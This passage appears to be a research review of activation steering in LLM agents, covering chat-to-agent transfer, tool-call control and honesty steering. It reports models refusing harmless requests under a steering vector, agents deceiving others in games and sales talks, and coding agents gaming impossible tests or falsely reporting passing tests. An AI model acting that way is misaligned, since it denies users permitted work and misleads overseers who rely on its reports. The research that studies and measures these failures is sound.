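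The tools were dummies that always worked and returned a fixed value, so tool failures couldn't distort the comparison. But the study also couldn't measure whether steered agents use tools accurately.

One of the two relevant vectors makes a model refuse harmless requests, and the other makes it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user too readily. Sycophancy is closer to dishonesty, but its vector increases the fault instead of correcting it. Pinto built both vectors from chat text and added them to every token at one layer, as in fixed-strength steering. Software then classified the replies as refusals or answers, or as agreement or disagreement, and matched blind human labels on 83.8% of a sample of 100 replies.

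### The vector arrives at near-full strength

Pinto tested whether a longer and busier context dilutes a steering vector before it reaches the model's output by measuring how much steering changed the residual stream's projection onto the vector at later layers. The change in the agent was 0.98 times as large as in chat for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.16 times for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.83 to 0.90 times for Gemma-2-9B.

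Pinto tracked the sycophancy vector through Qwen2.5-7B layer by layer and found that its contribution also persisted. It dipped slightly each time the agent read a tool result, but recovered within the next thought and did not shrink from turn to turn.

The effect on behaviour changed much more between chat and the agent. With a coefficient of 24, the refusal-inducing vector made Qwen2.5-7B refuse 25% of harmless requests in chat and 92.5% of the same requests in the agent. Without steering, it refused none of them in either setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, a coefficient of 4 raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points in chat but by only about one point in the agent.

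The sycophancy vector had 0.78 times as much effect in the agent as in chat, again on Qwen2.5-7B. The margin of error runs from 0.55 to 1.06, so the effect may not have changed. In a separate test on 101 items, the vector's effect clearly grew when the tool result supported the steered answer, but did not clearly change when the result contradicted it.

### Why Pinto dropped the single ratio

The first version summarised each comparison with a transfer ratio:

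T = change in behaviour in the agent / change in behaviour in chat

A ratio of 1 would mean that the coefficient works equally well in both settings. The trouble is that T depends heavily on the coefficient at which it is measured, as these results for the refusal-inducing vector on Qwen2.5-7B show:

| Coefficient | Added refusals in chat | Added refusals in the agent | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25.2 points | 92.5 points | 3.7 |
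| 32 | 73.0 points | 96.9 points | 1.3 |

The model, the vector and the requests are the same in both rows. T falls because the agent already refuses nearly every request at a coefficient of 24, so a larger coefficient can raise refusals only in chat. On Llama-3.1-8B, T rose from 0.06 at a coefficient of 4 to between 1.0 and 1.08 at higher ones. Depending on the coefficient, a reader could conclude that the vector hardly works in the Llama agent or that it transfers perfectly.

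Two response curves can differ in where they rise and in how high they go, and a single ratio combines both differences. The revised version shows this with 80 pairs of results. In every pair, the agent needed less steering than chat in one result and more in the other, though the margins of error on the two ratios overlapped in 9 of the pairs.

Pinto also retracted the claim that the effect has "no universal sign". All the ratios were positive, and a ratio below 1 means the effect is weaker, not reversed.

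### The half-effect dose

The revised version replaces the ratio with a half-effect dose, the coefficient at which steering reaches half of its full effect. To find it, Pinto steers a model at a series of coefficients, plots the responses and fits an S-shaped curve defined by its lower plateau, upper plateau, steepness and midpoint. The midpoint is the half-effect dose. The shift is the agent value minus the chat value, so a negative shift means that the agent needs less steering than the model does in chat.

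On Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal-inducing vector reaches half of its full effect at a coefficient of 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent, so the agent needs only 62% as much steering. An operator who wants half of the full effect and sets the coefficient to 33.0 after testing in chat would get nearly the full effect in the agent, which refused about 97% of harmless requests at a coefficient of 32.

These values don't exactly match the earlier table, where chat refusals had already passed half at a coefficient of 32. The gap is probably due to a change in scoring, since the revised version counts a refusal only if the reply is also coherent. But a separate estimate in the first version agrees well with the new one. On a log-odds scale, each unit of the coefficient pushed the agent 1.60 times as far as chat, and 33.0 divided by 20.6 is also 1.60. The same calculation for sycophancy gave 1.02, or practically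 no change.

The other models followed no common pattern:

| Model | Shift in half-effect dose (margin of error) | Amount the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.7 to −10.9 | Less than chat |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.3 to +0.8 | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.8 to +1.3 | More than chat |

The sizes of these shifts can't be compared across models because a unit of coefficient means something different in each one. Llama needs about 21% more steering as an agent than in chat. The direction of that shift does not depend on fitting a curve, but Pinto warns against treating its size as settled. Under a stricter rule that excludes the strongest settings, the shift is no longer statistically clear.

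A half-effect dose is also meaningless if the model has stopped writing sensibly. OLMo-2-7B's response to the refusal-inducing vector reversed once its coherence collapsed. At a coefficient of 43, none of its 200 chat replies was coherent, and only two of its agent replies were. The fitting procedure discarded the chat point but kept the agent point. Because two replies were too few to estimate an error, the software assigned the agent point the smallest error it allowed, so that point strongly influenced the curve. In the resulting fit, the agent appeared to need more steering than chat. Pinto treats this result as an artifact and excludes it from the conclusions.

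To catch such cases, Pinto fits a second curve to coherence and finds the coefficient at which coherence falls by half. The distance between this coefficient and the half-effect dose shows how far the operator can raise the coefficient before the output breaks down. For an honesty vector, this distance would be more useful than either number alone.

As steering got stronger, the agents became less coherent and also stopped following the ReAct format. These format failures make the results at the highest coefficients the least reliable. In a real agent, a reply that breaks the format may contain no usable tool call.

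### What could cause the shift

Qwen2.5-7B needed much less steering as an agent than in chat, which doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that longer prompts increase the norm of the activations. If they do, adding the same steering vector changes the activations' direction less, and every agent should need more steering than chat.

A second possible explanation for the shift is that the hook acts on more tokens in an agent, because there is more text. When Pinto matched the steered parts of the episode between chat and the agent, the shift kept its direction. The additional positions explained less than half of the shift.

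The chat prompt also contained an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, which could make refusals harder to induce in chat. Pinto's evidence that the instruction matters little comes from one model at one coefficient. But the instruction can't fully explain the differences between chat and agent, because its absence should make every agent easier to steer towards refusal, and the Llama agent was probably harder to steer that way.

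Pinto then tried to forecast the shift from measurements of the model's activations, without generating any text. The forecast looked accurate on four models. Pinto then recorded a prediction for another model before testing it, and the prediction was wrong. For now, an operator who moves a vector from chat to an agent has to measure the response curve again.

It is uncertain how far this applies to honesty vectors, because all the half-effect doses are for refusal, in models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the episodes were short. At the half-effect dose, at least 73% of Llama's episodes reached five turns, but only 4% did in the weakest result Pinto relies on. Pinto also added only fixed vectors, whereas steer-to-target and steer-to-mirror adjust the steering at each token to that token's projection. Their coefficients may therefore transfer better or worse.

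### How steering changes the number of tool calls

Pinto's agents received the same tool result whatever they did. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, counted the tool calls that steered agents chose to make. The March 2026 study covers 1,800 runs of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, one for each of 50 scenarios under each of 36 conditions. The agent could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Each run lasted up to five turns and used stored tool responses.

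Yap built vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference to the user. The autonomy vector worked best:

| Steering with the autonomy vector | Questions to the user per run | Other tool calls per run | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| α = 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| α = 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| α = 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
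| α = 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| α = 2, generated tokens only | 0.74 | 0.32 | 38% |

At α = 2, the agent started running code, which it had never done without steering, and almost stopped asking the user for help. At α = 3, the share of runs without a tool call was still slightly below the unsteered level, but at α = 5 the agent made no tool calls at all.

The vector for tool-use eagerness behaved less predictably. At α = 2, the share of runs with no tool call rose from 38% to 58%. At α = 3, it fell to 26%, and the agent made 4.3 calls per run, 88% of them web searches. An operator who tried only α = 2 would have thought the vector mainly suppressed tool use.

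Steering only the generated tokens had no clear effect. Yap concludes that this model decides whether to ask or act while it processes the prompt. With honesty vectors, steering only the generated tokens still gave a quarter to a half of the gain, so the conclusion may not hold for every trait. It may also depend on the architecture, since three quarters of this model's layers are recurrent. Recurrent layers carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at individual tokens.

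These figures measure the number of calls, not whether the calls were correct or useful. A search with a badly chosen query counts as much as a good one, and a run with no calls may still contain a good answer.

### Could an honesty vector change tool use by accident?

At α = 2, all five of Yap's vectors made the agent less likely to ask the user for help, including the one for deference. Yap interprets this as a single underlying tendency to act independently. Part of the pattern may come from the scoring, because a run counts as autonomous whenever the agent asks no questions, so an agent that has stopped making tool calls gets the same score as one that works alone.

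Vectors for different traits had similar effects on tool use even though they pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.086 between any two. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale, with 67 behaviours in three models. Steering one behaviour often changed others, and the similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of these side effects.

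This matters for honesty steering because the way the vector is made gives little reason to expect an effect on tool use. The honest and dishonest training responses are both written answers to a user, so the difference between them should contain little about calling tools. But even an honesty vector orthogonal to every known tool-use direction could change how often an agent searches, runs code or asks for help, so the operator would have to count the calls to detect a change.

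### The direction that decides whether to call a tool

A model's decision to call a tool can depend on one direction in its activations. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026), Gong, Han and colleagues found this direction in Qwen3-8B using pairs of coding requests that differed by one word. The model opened a tool call when asked to "write" a function, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They calculated the direction by averaging the difference in layer 24 activations at the last token of each prompt over 300 such pairs.

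They then added this vector to prompts that normally led to a text reply, and subtracted it from prompts that normally led to a tool call. On short coding prompts, either change reversed every decision. The same vector, rescaled for each task, also reversed every decision on requests to search the web, query a database or send an email.

The vector's effect was weaker in long episodes. Gong and colleagues applied it at single decision points in customer-service episodes from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents. The prompts were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and offered 16 to 43 tools.

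| Prompts for Qwen3-8B | Text replies turned into calls | Calls turned into text replies |
|---|---|---|
| Short coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| τ²-Bench episodes | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| τ²-Bench episodes, matched random vector | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Adding the vector raised the model's score for opening a tool call by an average of 19.4 in the long episodes and only 7.4 in the coding prompts, yet it changed fewer decisions in the long episodes, so the vector was not simply too weak for the longer context. As in Pinto's study, a strong internal effect did not guarantee a strong effect on behaviour. Transfer also varied between models, with success rates in τ²-Bench, averaged over adding and removing calls, ranging from 48% to 85% across seven models.

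Much of the tendency to call a tool comes from the prompt's format template, which shows how to write a call. With the full prompt, Qwen3-8B began a call on neutrally worded requests with an average probability of 85%. The probability fell to almost zero when the template was removed, and rose to nearly 100% when the template was kept but the role instructions and tool descriptions were removed, even on requests for analysis only. An operator who calibrates a steering vector under one template could therefore see quite different tool use under another.

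### Malformed calls and lost accuracy

Gong and colleagues did not check whether the agent chose a suitable tool, wrote valid arguments or finished the task. Two other studies that also used tool-use directions examined some of these questions.

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* tracks whether tool calls stay valid as the steering coefficient rises. Qwen3-4B's calls remained well formed at coefficients below 3. At 3, malformed calls appeared in one test environment, the one where the unsteered model used tools most. At large coefficients, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b called tools by invalid or unrecognised names. The raw tool-call rate includes these broken calls, so an increase in it hides both kinds of failure.

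Steering helped within the working range. Qwen3-4B correctly answered 29% of questions about obscure facts without searching, and 56% when steering made it search about 1.1 times per question. At a coefficient of 2, it chose the right tool for the question in between 90% and 100% of its calls. These were single questions, though, so a bad call had no later steps to affect.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, steered five models in both directions and lost accuracy either way. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B:

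| Condition | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calls per question | Current facts: accuracy | Current facts: calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.0% | 1.93 | 56.0% | 2.05 |
| Steering towards fewer calls | 48.3% | 0.35 | 45.0% | 1.50 |
| Steering towards more calls | 48.8% | 2.25 | 44.0% | 3.87 |

The model could do most of the maths without running code, so making four fifths fewer calls lowered its score by only 2.7 points. On questions about current facts, which require a search, a much smaller cut in calls lowered its score by 11 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that many of the maths calls were redundant, and that the unsteered model already partly balances using tools with answering directly.

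But extra searches alone shouldn't reduce accuracy by 12 points unless they are poor searches. The steering may also have hurt performance in other ways. The unsteered runs seem to have used a different prompt format, which could account for part of the loss in both rows.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses one vector per tool to change which tool a model calls. On ToolBench, a large collection of real programming interfaces, steering moved calls from one subject area to another but never between two interfaces in the same area. The paper leaves open whether the method can control multi-turn agents.

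### No function-calling scores under honesty steering

No published study appears to report a function-calling score for a model steered with an honesty vector. Herbster and colleagues measured knowledge, everyday instruction-following and conversation, none of which involves tools. The only direct evidence on whether honesty steering makes a model choose the wrong tool, omit an argument or break the format of a call comes from the tool actions in *Four Bridges*. Steering along other directions does cause such failures, starting at a coefficient that varies with the model and the vector, but those results don't establish a safe coefficient for honesty.

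The missing experiment would take fairly little work because it could use an existing benchmark, either τ²-Bench or the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which is a standard test of whether models call the right function with the right arguments. A researcher could run either one on Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3.6-27B at the published operating points, alongside matched random vectors.

A standard score would still miss the benefit of honesty steering. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks reward planning, correct calls and correct final answers. If a tool fails and the agent can't complete the task, an invented result and a truthful report of the failure both count as wrong. An honesty vector that replaced every invented result with an admission of failure, but caused a few incorrect calls, would look purely harmful on such a test. The experiment also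 needs tasks in which some tools fail, with a separate score for whether the agent reports the failure truthfully.

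## What honesty steering costs agents in their tasks

An honest agent can do worse than a dishonest one even if steering leaves its abilities intact. A sales agent that admits a product's faults will lose some customers whom a lie would have won. If steering also makes the agent misremember the price, it will lose others for a reason unrelated to honesty. An operator can't tell these losses apart using sales figures alone, but should treat them differently. Giving up the gains from deception is part of the purpose of honesty steering, while lost ability is damage that weaker or more selective steering might avoid.

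These comparisons help to tell them apart:

- Give the steered agent a task in which deception offers no advantage. Any fall in its score then reflects lost ability.
- Compare the steered agent with an unsteered one that is equally honest, for example because of its prompt. Giving up lies can't explain a gap between them.
- Count mistakes that honesty doesn't explain, such as invalid actions or choices that hurt the agent and help nobody.

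*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) applies this type of scoring to agents steered away from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It compares how often steered and unsteered agents exploit the scoring, falsely claim to have finished and succeed at the task. An agent that merely became weaker would exploit the scoring less often but also succeed less often.

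### A game that rewards silence

The most detailed test of an honesty vector in an agent is Four Bridges, a game that Casey and colleagues built on a Minecraft game engine. Four agents stand in the middle of four identical-looking rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is the death room. One agent, the informed agent, learns from a private message which room is the death room and that the others don't know it has this information.

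The agents have 35 seconds to exchange messages and another 35 seconds in which they can also vote for a room. Each vote is final, and the game announces it to everyone immediately. The scores are:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Alone in a food room | 2 |
| Sharing a food room with one other agent | 1 |
| In a food room with two or three others | 0 |
| In the death room, or no vote | −1 |

The scoring gives the informed agent a reason to deceive, although no instruction tells it to. There are four agents and only three food rooms, so if one of the others enters the death room, the remaining three can each have a food room to themselves. The informed agent can also earn the full 2 points honestly, by naming the death room and negotiating a plan that gives it a food room to itself.

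Three judge models label every message without knowing the agents' roles, the location of the death room or the result. Software then combines the labels with the votes to classify the informed agent's behaviour. Deception includes proposing the death room to another agent, making a false statement about a room, and staying silent while another agent plans to enter the death room. A game with both honest and deceptive behaviour counts as mixed.

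For the steering test, Qwen3.6-27B played the informed agent and three unsteered copies of Gemma 4 31B played the others. Casey and colleagues applied the honesty vector at layer 32 with steer-to-target, which still steers at α = 0. They ran 49 games at each strength:

| Condition | Deceptive | Mixed | Death room disclosed | Another agent in death room | Informed agent alone with food | Its average score |
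|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 86% | 6% | 2% | 92% | 80% | 1.80 |
| α = 0 | 67% | 16% | 6% | 80% | 76% | 1.76 |
| α = 12 | 35% | 24% | 39% | 69% | 71% | 1.71 |
| α = 24 | 4% | 29% | 67% | 12% | 35% | 1.33 |
| α = 36 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 0% | 27% | 1.27 |

In the few remaining games, the agent hinted that a room was risky without naming it as the death room.

The deception rate of 0% at α = 36 excludes four mixed games, so some deception remained in 8% of games. Mixed games were most common at medium steering strengths. In many mixed games, the agent directed another agent towards the death room and disclosed the danger later.

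### Why the informed agent lost points

The informed agent's score depended more on what happened to the other agents than on the steering strength, α. Raising α from 0 to 12 nearly halved the deception rate, but another agent still entered the death room in 69% of games, and the informed agent's score barely fell. The score dropped most between α = 12 and α = 24, when that share of games fell from 69% to 12%. Raising α further to 36 lowered the average score by only 0.06 points.

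The scores also rule out the most obvious mistakes in nearly every game. At α = 36, the agent scored 62 points over 49 games. It was alone with food in 13 of them, which earned 26 points. It earned the other 36 points in the remaining 36 games, which is possible only if it shared a food room with exactly one other agent each time. It therefore never entered the death room, shared a room with two others or missed the vote. At α = 24, the same arithmetic shows that it scored zero in only one game.

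Games between unsteered commercial models support the view that honesty does little harm to an agent's results unless others act on it. In 392 such games, the informed agent was alone with food 91% of the time, and it made little difference whether it was honest or deceptive. The other agents often doubted honest warnings, and at least one entered the death room in 81% of the games in which the informed agent disclosed it. The Gemma agents were more trusting. At α = 36, all 147 received a warning and only 4% voiced doubt.

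However, the steered agent lost more than its unfair advantage. If all four agents avoid the death room and spread out as evenly as possible, two are alone and two share a room. A player with no unfair advantage would then be alone half the time and average 1.5 points. The steered agent was alone in only 27% of games (margin of error roughly 16% to 40%).

Casey and colleagues attribute the cost to the change in behaviour, though they don't rule out lost capability. They note that the Gemma agents responded faster than Qwen, which ran on the researchers' own server, so the Gemma agents could act on a warning and take a room first. Steering probably contributed to this speed difference, although the researchers treat it as unrelated to the intervention. Steered replies were longer, so a turn took 8 to 17 seconds, compared with 7.6 to 11 without steering. The voting phase lasted 35 seconds,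 so a delay of a few seconds could affect who got a room.

A cleaner test would be to tell all four agents which room is deadly and compare Qwen's score with and without steering. No agent would have a secret to exploit, so a lower score with steering would reflect slower or worse play. Casey and colleagues did not run this condition or one with a matched random vector.

### What the checks found and what the cap hid

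Almost all of the agent's actions remained valid. Every vote registered, and no game action failed when the game ran it. The platform rejected two actions at α = 0 and one at α = 24, which was a repeated vote after voting had closed. At α = 36, one game contained a reply that was not valid JSON, the format the game requires.

Steering also made the agent take more initiative. Without steering, it never opened a game by proposing a plan for the group. At α = 36, it did so in 90% of games, counting only messages that reached the other agents. It stated a complete plan for all four agents in 38 of 49 games and never voted against its own plan, which a badly impaired model would have struggled to do.

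Because steering made the agent's messages longer, more of them were cut off. The game delivers only the first 256 characters of a message and doesn't tell the sender about the cut. The share of the agent's messages over this limit rose from 1% without steering to 23% at α = 36. Other agents still understood the warnings, but such cuts could cause failures in a task where the end of a message contains an essential detail.

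Repetition was a more serious problem, and the design of the game probably hid it. Casey and colleagues limited the private-thoughts field in each reply to 300 characters to keep responses fast, and they switched off Qwen's longer thinking mode. In the live games, between 0.3% and 0.5% of four-word sequences in the agent's replies were duplicates at every steering strength.

The researchers then replayed one recorded 40-turn game for each condition without the limit on thoughts, and allowed replies of up to 1,024 tokens. The share of duplicates rose from 0.1% without steering to 0.8% at α = 12, 0.9% at α = 24 and 9.8% at α = 36. At α = 12 and α = 24, some replies went back and forth between alternatives in new wording until they reached the token limit. At α = 36, one reply repeated a block of four sentences for 976 tokens, and the block returned in later turns because the agent's replies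 stayed in its prompt.

All the looping replies at α = 36 ended normally and were valid JSON, so a format check would have passed them. With only one replayed game per condition, the exact percentages mean little. But the loops appeared at the same strength that removed almost all deception, so the live games don't establish that this strength is safe for an agent that reasons at length.

### Adversarial training in the same game

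Fine-tuning produced a similar reduction in deception without the loops. Casey and colleagues compared steering with Continuous Adversarial Training for Consistent Honesty (CATCH), which Chang, Herbster and colleagues introduced in October 2026. CATCH trains a LoRA adapter towards honest answers and away from dishonest ones. During training, it also makes small changes to the input designed to make the model fail, so that the model learns to stay honest under pressure.

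The table compares the two methods in 49 games each. The repetition figures come from the uncapped replays.

| Measure | Unsteered | Steer-to-target, α = 36 | CATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with any deception | 45 | 4 | 3 |
| Games with another agent in the death room | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| Warned agents who voiced doubt | 10% | 4% | 37% |
| Informed agent alone with food | 80% | 27% | 37% |
| Messages over the length limit | 1% | 23% | 1% |
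| Duplicated four-word sequences | 0.1% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Calls to the model per game | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |

Steering and CATCH show no difference in deception when mixed games are counted, although the usual summary makes steering look more honest, with a deception rate of 0% against 6% for CATCH. The informed agent's own results were also too close to tell apart, with 13 games alone under steering and 18 under CATCH.

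The more important difference was how well the agents communicated. The CATCH agent disclosed the death room in 94% of games. Its warnings were short, which kept its messages within the limit, but the other agents questioned them more often. It stated a complete plan for the group in only four games. An agent can therefore tell the truth and still fail to help if it doesn't give others enough reason to believe it.

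In 34 games, the CATCH agent also sent the same chat message twice, once in the message field and once as a game action. The platform rejected the duplicates, so they did no harm. The agent's slowness had more effect. The adapter cut generation speed by about a third, from 16.8 to 11.0 tokens per second, because the researchers loaded it separately instead of merging it into the weights. In 15 of 49 games, the agent voted after the announced deadline, and the vote counted only because of a hidden grace period. The results may understate what CATCH could do on a faster server.

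Casey and colleagues write that CATCH matches selective honesty steering on MASK, Among Us and AuditBench while better preserving the model's usefulness. The game's results are consistent with that claim on repetition, but provide little evidence about knowledge or complex tool use. Tommaso Tosato is an author of the three papers on the steering rules, CATCH and the game, and no outside group has yet compared the methods.

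### Impostors that confess

In the social game Among Us, impostors have to mislead crewmates during discussions in order to win. Herbster and colleagues had language models play both roles, and steered the two impostors towards honesty while leaving the crewmates unsteered. With Llama-3.3-70B, the impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% under steer-to-target and to 20% under steer-to-mirror.

Herbster and colleagues argue that the change comes from honesty rather than poor play, since both rules restore honesty without measurably reducing capability. They left fixed-strength steering out of the game because it damages coherence, which would make the result hard to interpret.

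This argument holds for steer-to-mirror but not for steer-to-target on Llama, which lost 16 points on MMLU. The team's post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, also reports win rates from AlpacaEval, where 50% means no loss. Steer-to-mirror scored about 42% and steer-to-target about 9%, the same as the fixed rule the researchers had excluded. An impostor that writes much worse answers than usual might lose the game even if it kept lying.

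The 80% figure is therefore the better estimate of what honesty alone does on Llama. Steer-to-target also scored higher on MASK, so the further rise to 95% could reflect more honesty, but it could also reflect weaker play, or both. Results on Qwen3.6-27B make honesty more plausible as the main cause, because steering the impostors also raised the crewmates' win rate well above the unsteered level on that model, and steer-to-target lowered its MMLU score by less than a point.

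Steering the crewmates instead would directly measure lost ability. Crewmates have little need to lie, so an honesty vector that left their abilities intact should hardly change their win rate. If they won less often, part of the impostors' decline would probably also come from lost ability.

### Honesty against sales

A sales conversation allows more degrees of honesty than a game with a secret. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had a sales agent talk to a buyer agent for three rounds about a product with known strengths and weaknesses, then scored the seller separately on honesty and sales. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

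The researchers used principal component analysis to build their vector from 200 pairs of prompts that drew out truthful and untruthful statements. They added it at layers 10 to 15. In a separate test, they told the model to lie, and adding the vector with a coefficient of 1.0 raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%.

The researchers first used prompts to give the unsteered seller different personalities. Some sellers were more honest but sold less, while others sold more by misleading the buyer. The best sellers formed a Pareto frontier, meaning no other seller beat them on honesty or sales without doing worse on the other. They then steered the sellers with coefficients of up to 0.5.

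Steering towards honesty generally raised the honesty score and lowered the sales score, as expected if lies help to sell. But the steered sellers mostly ended up above the original frontier, so they sold more than equally honest unsteered sellers. If steering had mainly made the model a worse speaker, the steered sellers would have fallen below the frontier.

Steering in the other direction didn't improve the frontier at most levels of honesty, but it raised sales further among the least honest sellers. The vector could therefore increase the gains from deception as well as remove them.

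The result depends on the prompts that Huan and colleagues chose, because a better prompt could move the original frontier. If they steered each seller at several strengths, there were also more steered sellers than unsteered ones, and the best results from a larger group tend to look better by chance. The conversations lasted only three rounds, so errors had little time to accumulate, and the seller had no tools to misuse.

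Huan and colleagues also tested the model's general knowledge with MMLU. It scored 61.3% without steering, 59.4% at a coefficient of 0.5 and 59.7% at 1.0. This small drop suggests that steering slightly impaired abilities unrelated to lying, although steering towards dishonesty lowered the score further, to 57.1% at −0.5. A two-point change on a knowledge exam is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that lying may share some mechanisms with creative or hypothetical thinking, which would make it difficult to remove one without affecting the other.

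### Coding agents that cheat on their tests

Coding tasks can measure real ability separately from the gains from deception, because a program either meets its specification or doesn't. Researchers have steered coding agents away from this type of cheating, called specification gaming, but apparently not with an honesty vector. In their post, the researchers behind the honesty vector gave about a 50% chance that it also covers failures they hadn't tested, such as specification gaming.

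Several of these experiments use ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that alters the tests for a coding task so that they contradict the specification. An agent can pass only by cheating, for example by rewriting a test or hard-coding the expected output. An honest agent should report that the tests are impossible to satisfy.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, steered Qwen3.6-27B along a direction for a task going badly. They built it from short stories about everyday tasks, none of which involved cheating. In their ImpossibleBench episodes, the activations moved further along this direction over roughly ten turns before the agent cheated. The researchers then subtracted the direction at layer 51 while the agent worked on one impossible task. They measured the strength as a fraction of the length of the activation:

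| Strength subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies that point out the contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| 0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

The last column covers only replies to a rejected solution in runs without cheating. At a strength of 0.25, the agent still recognized that the tests were impossible, and its scores on general capability tests remained stable. It cheated less because it kept trying honest fixes for longer, which wasted attempts and often used up all its submissions.

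At 0.5, the agent stopped cheating because it no longer recognised failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after tool output showed that they had failed. Someone who measured only cheating would choose this setting as the best, although it made the agent's reports much less reliable. The same could happen with an honesty vector if a benchmark counted deliberate lies but not false statements made in error.

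Impossible tasks have no honest solution, so they can't show how steering affects the agent's rate of genuine success. A thesis from the University of California San Diego, *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, reports both rates for 103 tasks. It subtracted a cheating direction from several layers at once, either only while the model processed its prompt or throughout the run:

| Condition | Cheating | Legitimate solutions |
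|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Prompt only | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Prompt and generated tokens | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Steering only the prompt roughly halved the rates of both cheating and legitimate solutions, as would happen if the agent simply became less capable. Steering throughout the run was more selective, removing nearly nine tenths of the cheating but also about two fifths of the legitimate solutions. That meant about seven fewer tasks with cheating and about ten fewer solved legitimately.

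The ranking changed on the tasks where the model was most likely to cheat. Steering only the prompt eliminated cheating but produced legitimate solutions on just 31.3% of these tasks, while steering throughout produced legitimate solutions on 50% and cheating on 6.3%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 16 tasks, in which case the two methods would differ by one instance of cheating and three legitimate solutions.

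A more selective intervention may avoid much of this loss. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used activation capping at layer 35 to limit how far the reasoning of agents based on Qwen3.5-27B could move along the cheating direction. The agents' recorded runs reached 120 turns and averaged about 80,000 tokens.

Meek and colleagues also built one version of the direction in a way that should help preserve ability. Passages in which the agent decides to cheat and passages in which it refuses both tend to come just before it acts, so their activations have something in common. Subtracting one direction from the other cancelled this common part. Suppressing it along with cheating might also have interfered with the agent's ability to finish a turn.

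Meek and colleagues report that steering significantly reduced cheating without correspondingly significant losses in coherence or capability. They also found that steering vectors derived from coding tasks worked in other domains. Adding written principles against reward hacking to the prompt was also effective, but they expect such prompts to weaken in long runs, as software shortens the transcript or other agents add conflicting instructions.

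Steering can even improve an agent's work when it targets a habit that gets in the way. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) tested TACT, a steering method unrelated to honesty, in Qwen3.5-27B agents on realistic coding tasks. Steering at 10 of the model's 64 layers appeared to help the agents resolve more tasks. Intervening while an agent works is therefore not harmful in itself, even at many layers at once.

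## How damage builds up across turns

A bad reply matters less if its effects end there. In an agent they often don't, because each step starts from the results of earlier ones. Damage can build up over an episode in these ways:

- Each step has its own small risk of error, so a longer episode has a greater chance of going wrong somewhere.
- The transcript keeps everything the steered agent has written, and the model processes that text again on every later turn.
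- The KV cache can keep the internal states of steered tokens, and later tokens then attend to those altered states.

The remedies also differ. A format check on tool calls catches some errors at individual steps but doesn't remove steered text or steered states. Clearing the cache can remove steered states but leaves the transcript unchanged.

### Errors at individual steps

Suppose an agent makes a valid tool call with probability p, and an error in one call doesn't affect the next. The probability of n calls without an error is then pⁿ. In an invented example, steering lowers p from 99% to 97%:

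| Tool calls in the run | Error-free runs at 99% | Error-free runs at 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

If errors are independent, lowering an agent's success rate from 99% to 97% per call lowers its chance of completing 50 calls without an error from about 61% to 22%. To finish 90% of 50-call runs without an error, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.8% per call. A short test could easily miss the difference between the 99% and 97% agents, because in 20 runs of five calls each, the first would average about 19 error-free runs and the second about 17.

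Real agents can often retry, which makes an error-free run too strict a standard. If the software rejects an invalid call and the agent gets one more attempt, the call fails for good only when both attempts fail. For the agent with a 3% error rate, that happens in 0.09% of calls, as long as the second attempt is independent of the first. The next table gives the share of 50-call runs that end without a lasting error:

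| Assumption | 99% per call | 97% per call |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 61% | 22% |
| One independent retry | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| One retry, but half of the errors go unnoticed | 78% | 46% |
| One retry, but half of the retries repeat the mistake | 78% | 47% |

Independent retries almost close the gap, but the last two rows are probably closer to what happens under steering. A missing bracket produces an error message, but a well-formed call with the wrong file path may run without one. A retry is also likely to repeat the mistake, because the same vector acts on the second attempt and the failed first attempt is now part of the prompt. Retrying also can't undo an action such as sending a message to the wrong person.

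When there are no retries, correlated errors concentrate the damage in a few runs that go badly wrong. If 3% of runs fail at every call and the others never fail, the average success rate is still 97% per call, but 97% of runs are error-free, instead of the 22% expected if errors were independent. An operator therefore needs to know how errors cluster within runs as well as how often they occur.

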